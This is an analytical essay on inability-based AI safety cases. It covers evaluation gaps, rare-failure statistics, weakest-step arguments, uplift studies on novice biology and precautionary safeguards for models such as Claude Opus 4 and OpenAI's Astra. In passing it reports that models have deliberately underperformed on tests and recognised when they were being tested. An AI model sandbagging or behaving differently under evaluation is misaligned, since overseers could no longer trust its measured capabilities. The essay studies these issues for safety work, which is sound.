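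They want safety cases that begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Without this, they warn, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. They also object that the cyberattack template rests its claim about novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. And they criticise the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues would have regulators read beside every safety case. Its inventors meant it to replace safety cases, and the British Ministry of Defence, among others, reviewed the idea and rejected it.

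This complaint would stand even if Barnett and Thiergart were wrong and failed tests could prove inability. Feakins and colleagues would still want to know what the developer had done to make the model safe.

The comparison with aircraft is only partly fair, though. Engineers know why a wing holds, but AI developers mostly don't know why a model lacks a skill, so they have fewer design decisions to cite. The best candidate is the decision to remove material about biological and other weapons from the training data, which Feakins and colleagues include in their own example. This gives a reason to expect the model to fail, whereas a test shows only that it failed on that occasion. The reason may stop holding, because an attacker might restore the missing material, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledged about gpt-oss.

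### The evaluation gap

The objection has some official support. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with input from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be. According to the report, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure, good benchmark results don't carry over dependably to real use, and testers can't foresee every way a model might fail. The report notes that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but nobody can yet give comparable assurances about an AI model.

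Test scores can overstate or understate a model's capabilities, but only understatement weakens an inability argument. Multiple-choice tests inflate scores by letting models take shortcuts, and Bengio and colleagues say that benchmarks often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness. A developer who relies on an inflated score will think the model more dangerous than it is. The worrying evidence is that models have deliberately underperformed in experiments, and that by early 2026 it had become more common for them to tell a test from real use.

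Bengio and colleagues also set an upper limit, stating that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. They evidently think that some evidence of inability is good enough to report despite the gap. The evidence on biological weapons was weaker. In 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that their models would give novices meaningful help, so they released the models with extra safeguards rather than arguing that the models were incapable.

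The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has helped to spread the term "evaluation gap". *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that the gap exists. That consensus is only that evaluations predict poorly, which is a much weaker claim than Barnett and Thiergart's.

### Failing the easy task

Uneven capabilities do the most damage to the easiest-first rule, which lets a developer test the least sophisticated harmful attacks and infer that the model can't manage the others. Suppose a reviewer gives a model a 50% chance of managing a basic attack and a 10% chance of managing an advanced one, and the model then fails the basic attack. If the advanced attack requires the ability to do the basic one, the 10% falls to zero. If the two skills are unrelated, it stays at 10%. Between these extremes, the rule weakens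 gradually as the correlation between the skills falls. With a correlation of 0.5 and normally distributed scores, for example, the 10% falls to about 3%.

The first case is close to the truth for people, because they learn in sequence. Every expert hacker was once a beginner. But a language model learns from beginners' tutorials and research papers in the same training run, and it doesn't have to master the tutorials first. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might let it spot biological threats that humans miss. Nobody would call that ability an advanced form of some basic skill, since no human has the basic skill either.

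A ranking can also be wrong from the start if a red team goes by human difficulty, which was roughly the reverse of the models' order in Humanity's First Exam. (The exam doesn't show that a model which fails an easy task is more likely to succeed at a hard one. It compares types of question, and the easiest-first rule needs a comparison across models.)

Unevenness weakens some proxies more than others. A basic task may be part of the advanced one, or it may only be something that people who can do the advanced task can usually do too. Unevenness makes the second kind of proxy useless, but it affects the first kind less because a model can't skip a step that the task requires. But many steps that seem to be required are required only for humans. A person who can't read a network diagram may be unable to plan an intrusion, while a model with poor vision can take the same information as text.

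The rule also assumes that a model too weak to help a beginner is too weak to help an expert. It seems quite possible that an uneven model could help an expert but not a beginner, because an expert can cover for its weaknesses and check its work. For example, the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed a professional mathematician to guide Claude. A study of whether Claude could turn a beginner into a competent student would have given little evidence of whether it could help an expert produce such a proof.

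A developer can fix the rule by measuring which attacks the model finds easiest, or by testing advanced attacks directly. The template permits both, because Goemans and colleagues ask for "at least" the easiest risk models. But either fix brings back much of the work of testing everything, which the rule was meant to avoid.

### One open route is enough

An inability argument has to rule out every route to the harm, because an attacker needs only one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this to catastrophes in general: blocking one pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but supporting a claim about overall risk requires examining alternative routes and the weaknesses they share.

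Imagine 20 routes to the same harm. After testing, a reviewer puts the chance that the model can manage any given route at 2%, which sounds reassuring. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%$$

If the model has either all 20 abilities or none, the chance is 2%. In an intermediate case, where the routes form four groups of five and only the groups are independent of each other, it is about 8%. The test results are the same in each case, so the reviewer's conclusion depends almost entirely on how the model's skills are related, which separate results for each route don't show.

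The total is closer to 2% if the AI's skill profile is predictable, with skills that move together, and closer to 33% if it is unpredictable. If the routes are independent, the reviewer would need to reduce their doubt about each one to about 0.1%, a standard twenty times stricter, to bring the total down to 2%.

Closely linked skills also have a drawback, because in the one case in fifty where the reviewer is wrong, all 20 routes are open at once. Poor elicitation could easily make the reviewer wrong about every route, because testers who used weak scaffolding on one probably used it on the rest.

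The calculation can overstate the risk because it treats success on any one route as enough for harm. Some harms need a long chain of steps that must all succeed, and the probability of completing the chain falls with each added step. The calculation can also understate the risk, since it includes only the routes that somebody has listed. Goemans and colleagues leave open the question "Have we identified all relevant risk models?" and say that such uncertainty may be the core challenge for these safety cases.

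### One success in two hundred

Even on a single route, a model may have an ability that shows itself only occasionally. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that *n* tries all fail is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the success rate is 1%, 300 tries will all fail about 5% of the time. So after 300 failures, a tester can say with the usual 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failed tries gives a good approximation of this limit. The forty failed break-ins imagined earlier would rule out only success rates above about 7%.

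An attacker who can try many times can succeed even if the success rate per try is well under 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives exact figures for a rate of 0.5%. The probability that a thousand tries all fail is only 0.0067, so a persistent attacker has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who makes 299 tries on the same model has a 22% chance of seeing only failures. That tester would correctly conclude that the rate is below 1%, even though an attacker making a thousand tries would almost certainly succeed.

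This works only if the attacker loses little with each failed attempt and can recognize a success, as in a private search of published code for flaws. On a live network, if each failed attempt carries a 1% risk of detection that ends the attack, a model with a 0.5% success rate has only about a one-in-three chance of getting in before the defenders notice. In a laboratory, where a failed attempt can take weeks and use up materials, a thousand tries may be impractical.

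Wide use has the same effect as persistence, because millions of people trying once each can produce a rare result that one person might need many attempts to get. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can make low-probability events certain to happen eventually.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how large a test for harmful outputs would have to be, and the same arithmetic applies to tests of ability. The figures below are the chance that a test finds no harmful outputs from a model that produces them at the stated rate.

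| True rate | 520 tries | 2,100 tries | 10,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. It would almost never miss a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred tries but would usually miss one that occurs once in ten thousand.

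Real tests do somewhat worse because their tries aren't independent. Testers often write many versions of one question, and a model that fails one version is more likely to fail the next. With 25 versions of each question and a correlation of just 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction reduces 300 tries to the equivalent of roughly 88 independent ones. As a rough guide, that raises the ceiling from 1% to over 3%.

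Researchers can mislead themselves this way. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on how models respond to rare tool failures. A first analysis found no tool failures in any of 90 sets of trials at the three lowest failure rates, because there were too few trials. On a graph, this result would have looked exactly like the collapse in behaviour that the hypothesis predicted.

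### Engineers extrapolate too

Defenders of inability arguments can reply that every engineering discipline draws conclusions from limited samples. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes a well-established method in mechanical and electrical engineering that certifies a system to a chosen reliability when a planned series of tests produces no failures. The method uses the same binomial arithmetic as above. Defenders could argue that if it is acceptable for machinery, it should have some value for AI.

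*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) had some success predicting rare outputs from AI models. For harmful outputs about 19 substances, its method used between 100 and 1,000 test queries, none of which had a high probability of producing the output, to predict how often high-probability queries would appear in later use. The choice of statistical method mattered a great deal, because a more conventional curve badly underestimated the rarest cases. A test can therefore provide information about events it never observed, if the tester records how close the model came to failing as well as whether it failed.

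The reply depends on the test sample resembling later use. The simple form of zero-failure testing assumes the same probability of failure on every run, which is reasonable for bolts from one production line. Kaur shows that without some such assumption, a clean result sets no limit on harm in use if the harm is concentrated in a region that the test almost never samples. Attackers look for such regions. Testers also deliberately leave out dangerous tasks that nobody could test safely.

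Sampling can therefore support a claim such as "this model succeeds at this sort of exercise less than 1% of the time", but it can't by itself show how often the model would succeed at a real attack. Engineers usually extend test results to real conditions with a theory of why things break. For AI models, the nearest substitute is evidence that skills are correlated.

### How much proof is enough

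Another reply is that the objection demands total proof, which no industry provides. Feakins and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that total proof is not the standard. Nuclear plants always carry some risk of a radiological spill. British safety regulation requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and lets them stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly proposes that the evidence an assessor demands should depend on the claim, how severe errors could be and whether they are reversible.

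A lower standard of proof answers the weaker version of the objection, which holds that failed tests are worthless because they leave some doubt. But Barnett and Thiergart also claim that a failed test isn't strong evidence on its own. Lowering the standard doesn't answer that claim, and the standard for catastrophic harms isn't very low.

Kaur quantifies the standard. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, the evidence has to shift those odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a harmful output once in 100 tries and "safe" means half that rate, 915 tries without a harmful output are enough. If the unsafe rate is one in 1,000, it takes 9,204 such tries, and at one in 10,000 it takes 92,097. Even a standard well short of proof can therefore be unattainable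 when the dangerous event is rare.

### When failure is strong evidence

The best reply is that a model's failures are evidence of its limits, and sometimes strong evidence. If tests could never provide evidence of a model's limits, nobody would have grounds to believe that GPT-2 can't plan a cyberattack. Everyone believes this because many people have used GPT-2 and seen how badly it does at much simpler tasks.

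Kaur shows how strong the evidence from a clean result can be. After 520 tries without a harmful output, the odds shift by almost 14 to 1 towards a rate of 0.5% and away from 1%. One harmful output would still have shifted them towards 0.5%, by almost 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five. A clean result is less informative when harmful outputs would have been unlikely anyway, so if both rates are ten times lower, 520 clean tries shift the odds by only 1.3 to 1.

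For capabilities, this means asking how often the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. A developer can estimate that with a positive control, by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability. Suppose the procedure brings out the ability nine times in ten and never reports a false success. A reviewer who initially put the chance that the model has the ability at 50% should then lower it to about 9% after one failure. If the procedure works only three times in ten, the reviewer should lower it only to about 41%. The number of questions in the test hardly matters here. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, each building on the last, that counts as one attempt to bring out the ability.

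Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a failure is strong evidence or almost none. Publishing it would take little effort and would answer part of Barnett and Thiergart's complaint that nobody can judge whether elicitation was adequate.

The control would not fully answer the objection. The abilities of a model that recognizes a test and holds back will be harder to elicit than the reference model's were. A model that does not hold back but has uneven abilities raises a similar problem, since it may have the ability in a form the reference model lacks and need a different prompt or tool to show it. The control is most convincing when the two models are similar, and a developer with a new and more capable model has the least reason to assume that they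 are.

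## The view that a model's weak spots prevent catastrophe

Uneven skills can also support a developer's safety case. Some catastrophes would take many steps that all have to succeed, so a model that is very bad at one of them can't cause the catastrophe, however good it is at the rest. On this view, a developer only has to show that its model has a severe weakness at one necessary step, not that it is weak at everything.

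Morris and colleagues give a cautious version of the argument. They suggest that a highly jagged system may be too specialized to carry out a complex plan across several fields, so it still depends on people for the parts it can't do. Those people would probably also oversee it more closely. Such a system is therefore arguably less likely to escape human control than a smoother one.

Their warning sign is a rising floor, meaning improvement in a model's weakest abilities. Planning a biological attack, for example, requires combining reasoning with knowledge of the field, and a higher, smoother floor may mean that a model is becoming able to do so. They also expect a higher floor to make new dangerous peaks more likely. But they warn against tracking only the floor, since a sudden peak could then come as a surprise. They don't measure how jaggedness relates to risk.

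A model's ability to carry out a harmful plan is limited by the weakest of the skills the plan requires. A model that miscounts coffee mugs might still be able to break into a power station's network, because the break-in doesn't require that skill. Measures of general ability could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

### As strong as the weakest step

Economists have a model for work of this sort, which Michael Kremer published in 1993. Collins, in *Kremer’s O-ring theory of economic development*, explains that the name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one minor part, an O-ring, failed in the cold while thousands of other components were in order. In Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, production consists of a series of tasks, and a worker's skill is the probability *q* of doing a task properly. With everything else held fixed,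 expected output is proportional to the product

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

Suppose a project has ten tasks, and a model has a 99% chance of success on nine of them but only 10% on the last. It will complete the project about 9% of the time. Perfecting the nine strong tasks raises that only to 10%, while improving the weak one to 50% raises it to about 46%. Extra help of the same quality doesn't solve the problem either. The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* notes that the theory assumes several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker.

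Multiplying the tasks' success rates gives the chance of success for a single attempt in which nobody can repair a failure. The Challenger launch was such an attempt. But if an attacker can easily retry the weak task and recognize a success, 20 independent tries could raise the chance of succeeding at that task from 10% to 88%.

### Five necessary steps

A reviewer usually has a further problem, which is not knowing whether the model can do a given step at all. Imagine a plan with five necessary steps, and a reviewer who gives each a 50% chance of being within the model's reach. If the five abilities are independent, the chance that the model can do all of them is

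$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

If the model has either all of the abilities or none of them, the chance is 50%. The unpredictable profile is therefore much safer here, although it was much more dangerous when there were twenty alternative routes to the same harm. Unevenness lowers risk when every step is needed and raises it when any one route is enough.

Most real threats have several routes, each with several steps. If there are 20 routes of five steps each, and all hundred steps are independent, the chance that the model can complete at least one route is about 47%. That is far above the 3% for a single route and nearly as high as the 50% for abilities that move together. Extra routes don't raise the chance, however, if they all share a step that the model can't do and nobody else supplies.

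The calculation also assumes that the model works alone. If a person supplies two of the five steps, the model needs only the other three, and the 3% becomes 12.5%. (In the case where the abilities move together, the figure stays at 50%, because the person adds nothing that the model wouldn't have had anyway.)

### Biology on paper

Biology is the best field for testing this view, because researchers have run several trials with human participants and there is a well-known candidate for a weak spot. A language model can describe a laboratory technique but cannot physically perform it. Many people have therefore hoped that the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and find hard to put into words, would stop a beginner with a good model from making progress.

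Written tests don't measure that barrier. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. It has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true one and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, well above what guessing would achieve. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialties.

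In its 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested people who were using the model. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, participants with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which was 2.53 times the internet-only score.

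However, every participant made at least one critical error. A plan can score well on average and still fail as a whole, as the O-ring model predicts. Similarly, in another of Anthropic's tests, the models could satisfy either of two requirements in a design task, but none could satisfy both at once.

No model could have reached the upper risk threshold in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times, or 80 percentage points, would create significant additional risk. But the internet group scored 25%, so a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high, or 75 points higher. Anthropic still considered Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times too high to rule out the danger, and gave the model stronger protections.

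*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains. The researchers gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet. But the written tests relied on just ten of the participants, each of whom answered many questions.

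Models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices were frequently the weak step in these tests because they didn't know how to get the best answer out of the model or which answer to trust.

### Biology in the laboratory

The laboratory evidence suggests the opposite. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resembled parts of the process of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

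The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The two groups did not differ meaningfully, with four of the 77 people with access to models completing all three (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The details are somewhat more favourable to the models. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance or a large benefit.

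So few people finished that the trial could not reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against a huge benefit from the models of that summer, but weak evidence against a modest one.

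| Study | Participants | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Models and expert virologists | Written questions | o3 | Better than 94% of experts |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plan | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% and 42%, against 25% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based tasks | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.16 times as accurate |
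| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 families, with newer models from August | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |

The studies used models of roughly the same generation, so better models can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that in a written test, an expert has already noticed the problem and put it into precise technical language. A novice at the bench has to realise that something has gone wrong, decide what to ask, and judge whether the reply makes sense. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of what they were looking at, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at cell culture, so asking too little can't be the whole explanation.

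The studies also measure success differently. A written test scores each question separately, while the laboratory trial's main measure counted only participants who completed the whole chain of tasks. Of the 77 people with access to models, about 53 managed the cell culture, 12 managed molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), and four completed all three core tasks. A model could be quite useful at most of the steps without much changing how many people completed all three.

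### Clumsy hands or bad advice

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, the RAND Corporation researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, as a barrier for novices. They point to a Norwegian extremist who taught himself difficult chemical work, and say that much of what such a project needs can be put into words. They also held dialogues with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged the guidance accurate. However, accurate guidance does not show that a novice could succeed with it, which the later laboratory trial tested more directly.

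Yet the trial doesn't show that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Cloning went much worse, even though part of it consists of choices a person can make at a computer.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the notebooks and chat transcripts to find where the cloning had failed. Of the 77 people with models, 60 had requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made choices in their final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied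 by the original count.

If all 60 had made the right choices and done as well at the bench as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, wrong advice accounted for a good part of what looked like a hands-on barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

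*Tacit knowledge* is also too broad a term for a safety case. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) separate skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of practice. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that someone intent on harm may not need it. The trial is some evidence against being too confident about this, since only nine of 153 people had completed the core tasks after eight weeks, although the participants had no teacher and worked four hours a day.

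A large improvement in laboratory skill would not raise the overall danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The smaller overall increase is what one would expect if other stages also hold attackers back, though it could equally reflect a belief that most of the risk comes from people who aren't novices.

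### Filling the weak spot

The main reply to the weakest-step argument is that nobody has to use a model alone. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, adapts the O-ring model to a person and an AI who share the work. If dividing the tasks costs little, each goes to whichever of the two is better at it, and the output is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(q_i^{\text{human}},\ q_i^{\text{AI}}\right)$$

A person and an AI together can complete a plan that either would probably fail alone. Suppose a plan has four tasks. The AI has a 90% chance of success on each of the first three and 10% on the fourth, while the person has a 30% chance on each of the first three and 90% on the fourth. Alone, the AI completes the plan about 7% of the time and the person about 2%. If each does the tasks they are better at, they complete it about 66% of the time. A model's weak spot therefore protects against misuse only if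 the people who would misuse it are weak in the same place. This is a serious problem for the view that weak spots prevent catastrophe, because models with uneven capabilities are typically weak at things people find easy.

Coey adds that some work is too messy to divide, so a person has to hand over the tasks a model does badly along with those it does well. Laboratory work may be like this, since the person doing the experiment also has to notice what needs asking. That would help explain why the novices gained so little. A trained biologist would be better able to divide the work, but the trial provides almost no evidence about trained biologists. One of its co-authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), says that studies of expert teams will be substantially harder to run and that researchers should start piloting them now.

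Other models can fill gaps too. In the five-step example, suppose an attacker has two models, each with an independent 50% chance of being able to do each step. At least one of them has a 75% chance of being able to do any given step, so the pair has about a 24% chance of covering all five, compared with 3% for one model. The real gain would be smaller because different models tend to share weaknesses, as they did on the hardest variants in Humanity's First Exam. A second model from a similar training process is a poor substitute for a person with different skills.

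Tools are beginning to make up for even a model's lack of hands. In the experiments behind *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments. The researchers still designed the experiments and operated the bench, so the laboratory was some way from being automated, but the model did more than advise on the physical work.

Some related weaknesses remain. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures during real work. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. *LABBench2* (2026) found that accuracy fell by 26% to 46% when biology questions became more realistic, for instance by requiring models to write out an answer or find the relevant file. A developer could reasonably cite results like these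 to show that a weakness exists, but not that it will last.

Weak spots can disappear quickly. Google's models went from well below the human average on visual puzzles to above it in one generation. In July 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones. So the company was no longer relying on the model's inability, at least for known weapons.

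Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* argues that AI capabilities will probably stay extremely uneven. Even so, weak spots may not go on protecting people, because a safety case relies on one particular weakness. If a model loses that weakness and develops another that doesn't affect safety, its capabilities are still as uneven as before, but it is more dangerous.

Coey also objects to judging AI by its worst performance, even as a precaution. By the time a very jagged model reaches human level at its weakest task, it will be far above human level at most others, so its worst performance is a lagging indicator. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* similarly predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. Morris and colleagues' warning sign seems more useful for a model acting alone,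 which needs the skills for every step, than for one that people are misusing. Even a model acting alone might get round a weakness by paying someone or using another system.

### What the safety case would have to show

A developer who wanted to rest a safety case on a weak spot would have to support four claims:

1. Every route to the harm includes the step in question, for a model as well as for a person.
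2. The model can't do the step, or help much with it, even with strong elicitation and many attempts.
3. The attackers the case covers can't get the step done in some other way, such as by learning it, hiring someone, or using a tool or another model.
4. The weakness will last until the next test, and the developer can restrict the model if it doesn't.

Such a case holds only if every claim in it is true. The laboratory trial shows how demanding that is. Suppose a developer in late 2025 had argued that its model was safe because novices couldn't do the laboratory work. The first claim would have been plausible for biological weapons, which are hard to make without laboratory work of some kind. The trial would have given the second claim moderate support, weakened by the low completion rates and the participants' inexperience with models.

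The third claim would have failed for everyone except novices working without help. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. Very few of those graduates would want to hurt anyone, but laboratory skill is too common to be a general barrier. The developer would have had to limit the case to novices and find another argument for everyone else.

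As for the fourth claim, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and by November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models avoided several of the errors that had held the novices back. METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker written tests for the models released in between. It says this schedule works only if the company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do that, so it would have to show that the weakness will persist through every later improvement in tools and training for as long as people keep copies.

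## The view that what cannot be ruled out should be assumed

Barnett and Thiergart think that development should stop if a developer can't show that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. A less drastic position is that the developer should act as if the model had crossed the capability threshold, and give it the protections that a dangerous model would need. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a developer adds protections once somebody shows that the model is dangerous.

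A developer can follow the rule while believing that its model is probably harmless. The chance of danger only has to be too high to ignore, and how high that is depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *C* be the cost of protecting a harmless model, *L* the cost of leaving a dangerous one unprotected, and *p* the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Protection is worthwhile when

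$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 100 times as bad as protecting a harmless one, protection is justified once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. A developer that was 95% sure its model was harmless would still have to protect it. The threshold is higher if the protections work badly, rising to about 2% if they prevent only half of the harm.

### Claude Opus 4

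Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models above the threshold needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, which was stronger than the Level 2 protections on all of Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic said at the time that Level 3 was also required for any model it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

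Anthropic had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need Level 3 protections. In the weapons-planning trial, Opus 4's users scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group. Anthropic had not settled whether Opus 4 needed Level 3, so it applied the protections as a precaution. It had begun preparing them before it knew which model would need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). To prevent misuse, it ran classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. To prevent theft, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

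The decision still depended on an inability argument, because Anthropic had to rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level, Level 4, and said it had. The post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company had not publicly defined Level 4, despite promising in 2023 to do so by the time it reached Level 3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

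Nobody has since established whether Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial that summer suggests that the precaution may have been unnecessary against novices, but the trial was too small to settle the question. By July 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known weapons. By the company's own assessment, then, the protections were at most about fourteen months early.

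### OpenAI's Astra

The second decision had a clearer outcome. OpenAI's safety framework has a Critical threshold above the High one that its researchers used for gpt-oss. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
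- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and it published no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

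Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. The published evidence came from three kinds of test. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model at the High level, and did so with far less output. It also used two previously unknown flaws. Finally, experts directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and produced working attacks.

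The perfect score alone could not have shown that the model was Critical, since a model well below that level might also reach the maximum on known flaws. The expert tests were stronger evidence because they came close to the dangerous task, so OpenAI had little need to infer one ability from another. But they don't quite meet the first condition, which requires success against "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, and a model with uneven skills might do worse on others. The company had to judge whether the model's abilities were broad enough, but an error in this case would have led to too much protection rather than too little.

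Astra best illustrates what the rule can achieve. A developer that waited for proof would have worked with a Critical model for those twenty-five days under controls meant for a weaker one.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The third decision concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic regards automated research as the threat most likely to transform the world, partly because models that speed up AI development could bring on many other dangers faster than people can prepare. In the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the threshold was the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The company tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do something easier, replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It concluded that the model could not, and that the risk was therefore very low.

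| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software engineering problems | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of research tasks | 0.613, above the "rule-out" line of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody reported as expecting it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
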